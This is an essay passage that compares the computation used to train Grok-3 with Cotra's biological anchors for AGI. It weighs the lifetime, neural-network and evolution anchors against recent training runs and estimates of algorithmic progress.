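Training Grok-3 took 10^26 operations, a hundred times Cotra's estimate for a human lifetime. If a lifetime's computation had been enough with the training methods of the time, developers would have reached human-level AI some years ago. So the lifetime anchor was much too low as a prediction of the computation needed to train the first AGI. It could still be an accurate estimate of what is possible with better methods, because a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped and learns to talk from far fewer words than a language model needs.

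The neural-network anchors assume the algorithms of 2020, so they need a different comparison. If the largest training runs have kept growing at Epoch's rate since Grok-3, they now use nearly 10^27 operations. If algorithms have also become three times as efficient each year since 2020, the same training would take roughly 10^30 operations with the 2020 algorithms. That is Cotra's short-horizon anchor, which she weighted at 20%. AI has become very capable at about this level, but the next anchor is a thousand times higher, and we can't tell from today's models which of the two is closer to what AGI needs.

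The evolution anchor is fifteen orders of magnitude above the computation used to train Grok-3. Part of the gap exists because the two estimates cover different things. Cotra's figure includes every animal that ever had a nervous system, while Epoch's covers one successful training run and leaves out earlier experiments and failures. Even if those experiments and failures used a thousand times as much computation as the final run, the gap would still be twelve orders of magnitude. If we also counted the thinking of a hundred thousand researchers, each using 10^24 operations in the first 32 years of life, that would add 10^29 operations, still a trillion times less than evolution's total.

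If developers reached AGI tomorrow with a training run of 10^27 operations, the amount of computation attributed to evolution would have been a correct upper limit. A limit of 10^35 operations would also have been correct, and it is a million times lower, so it would have been closer to the amount actually needed.
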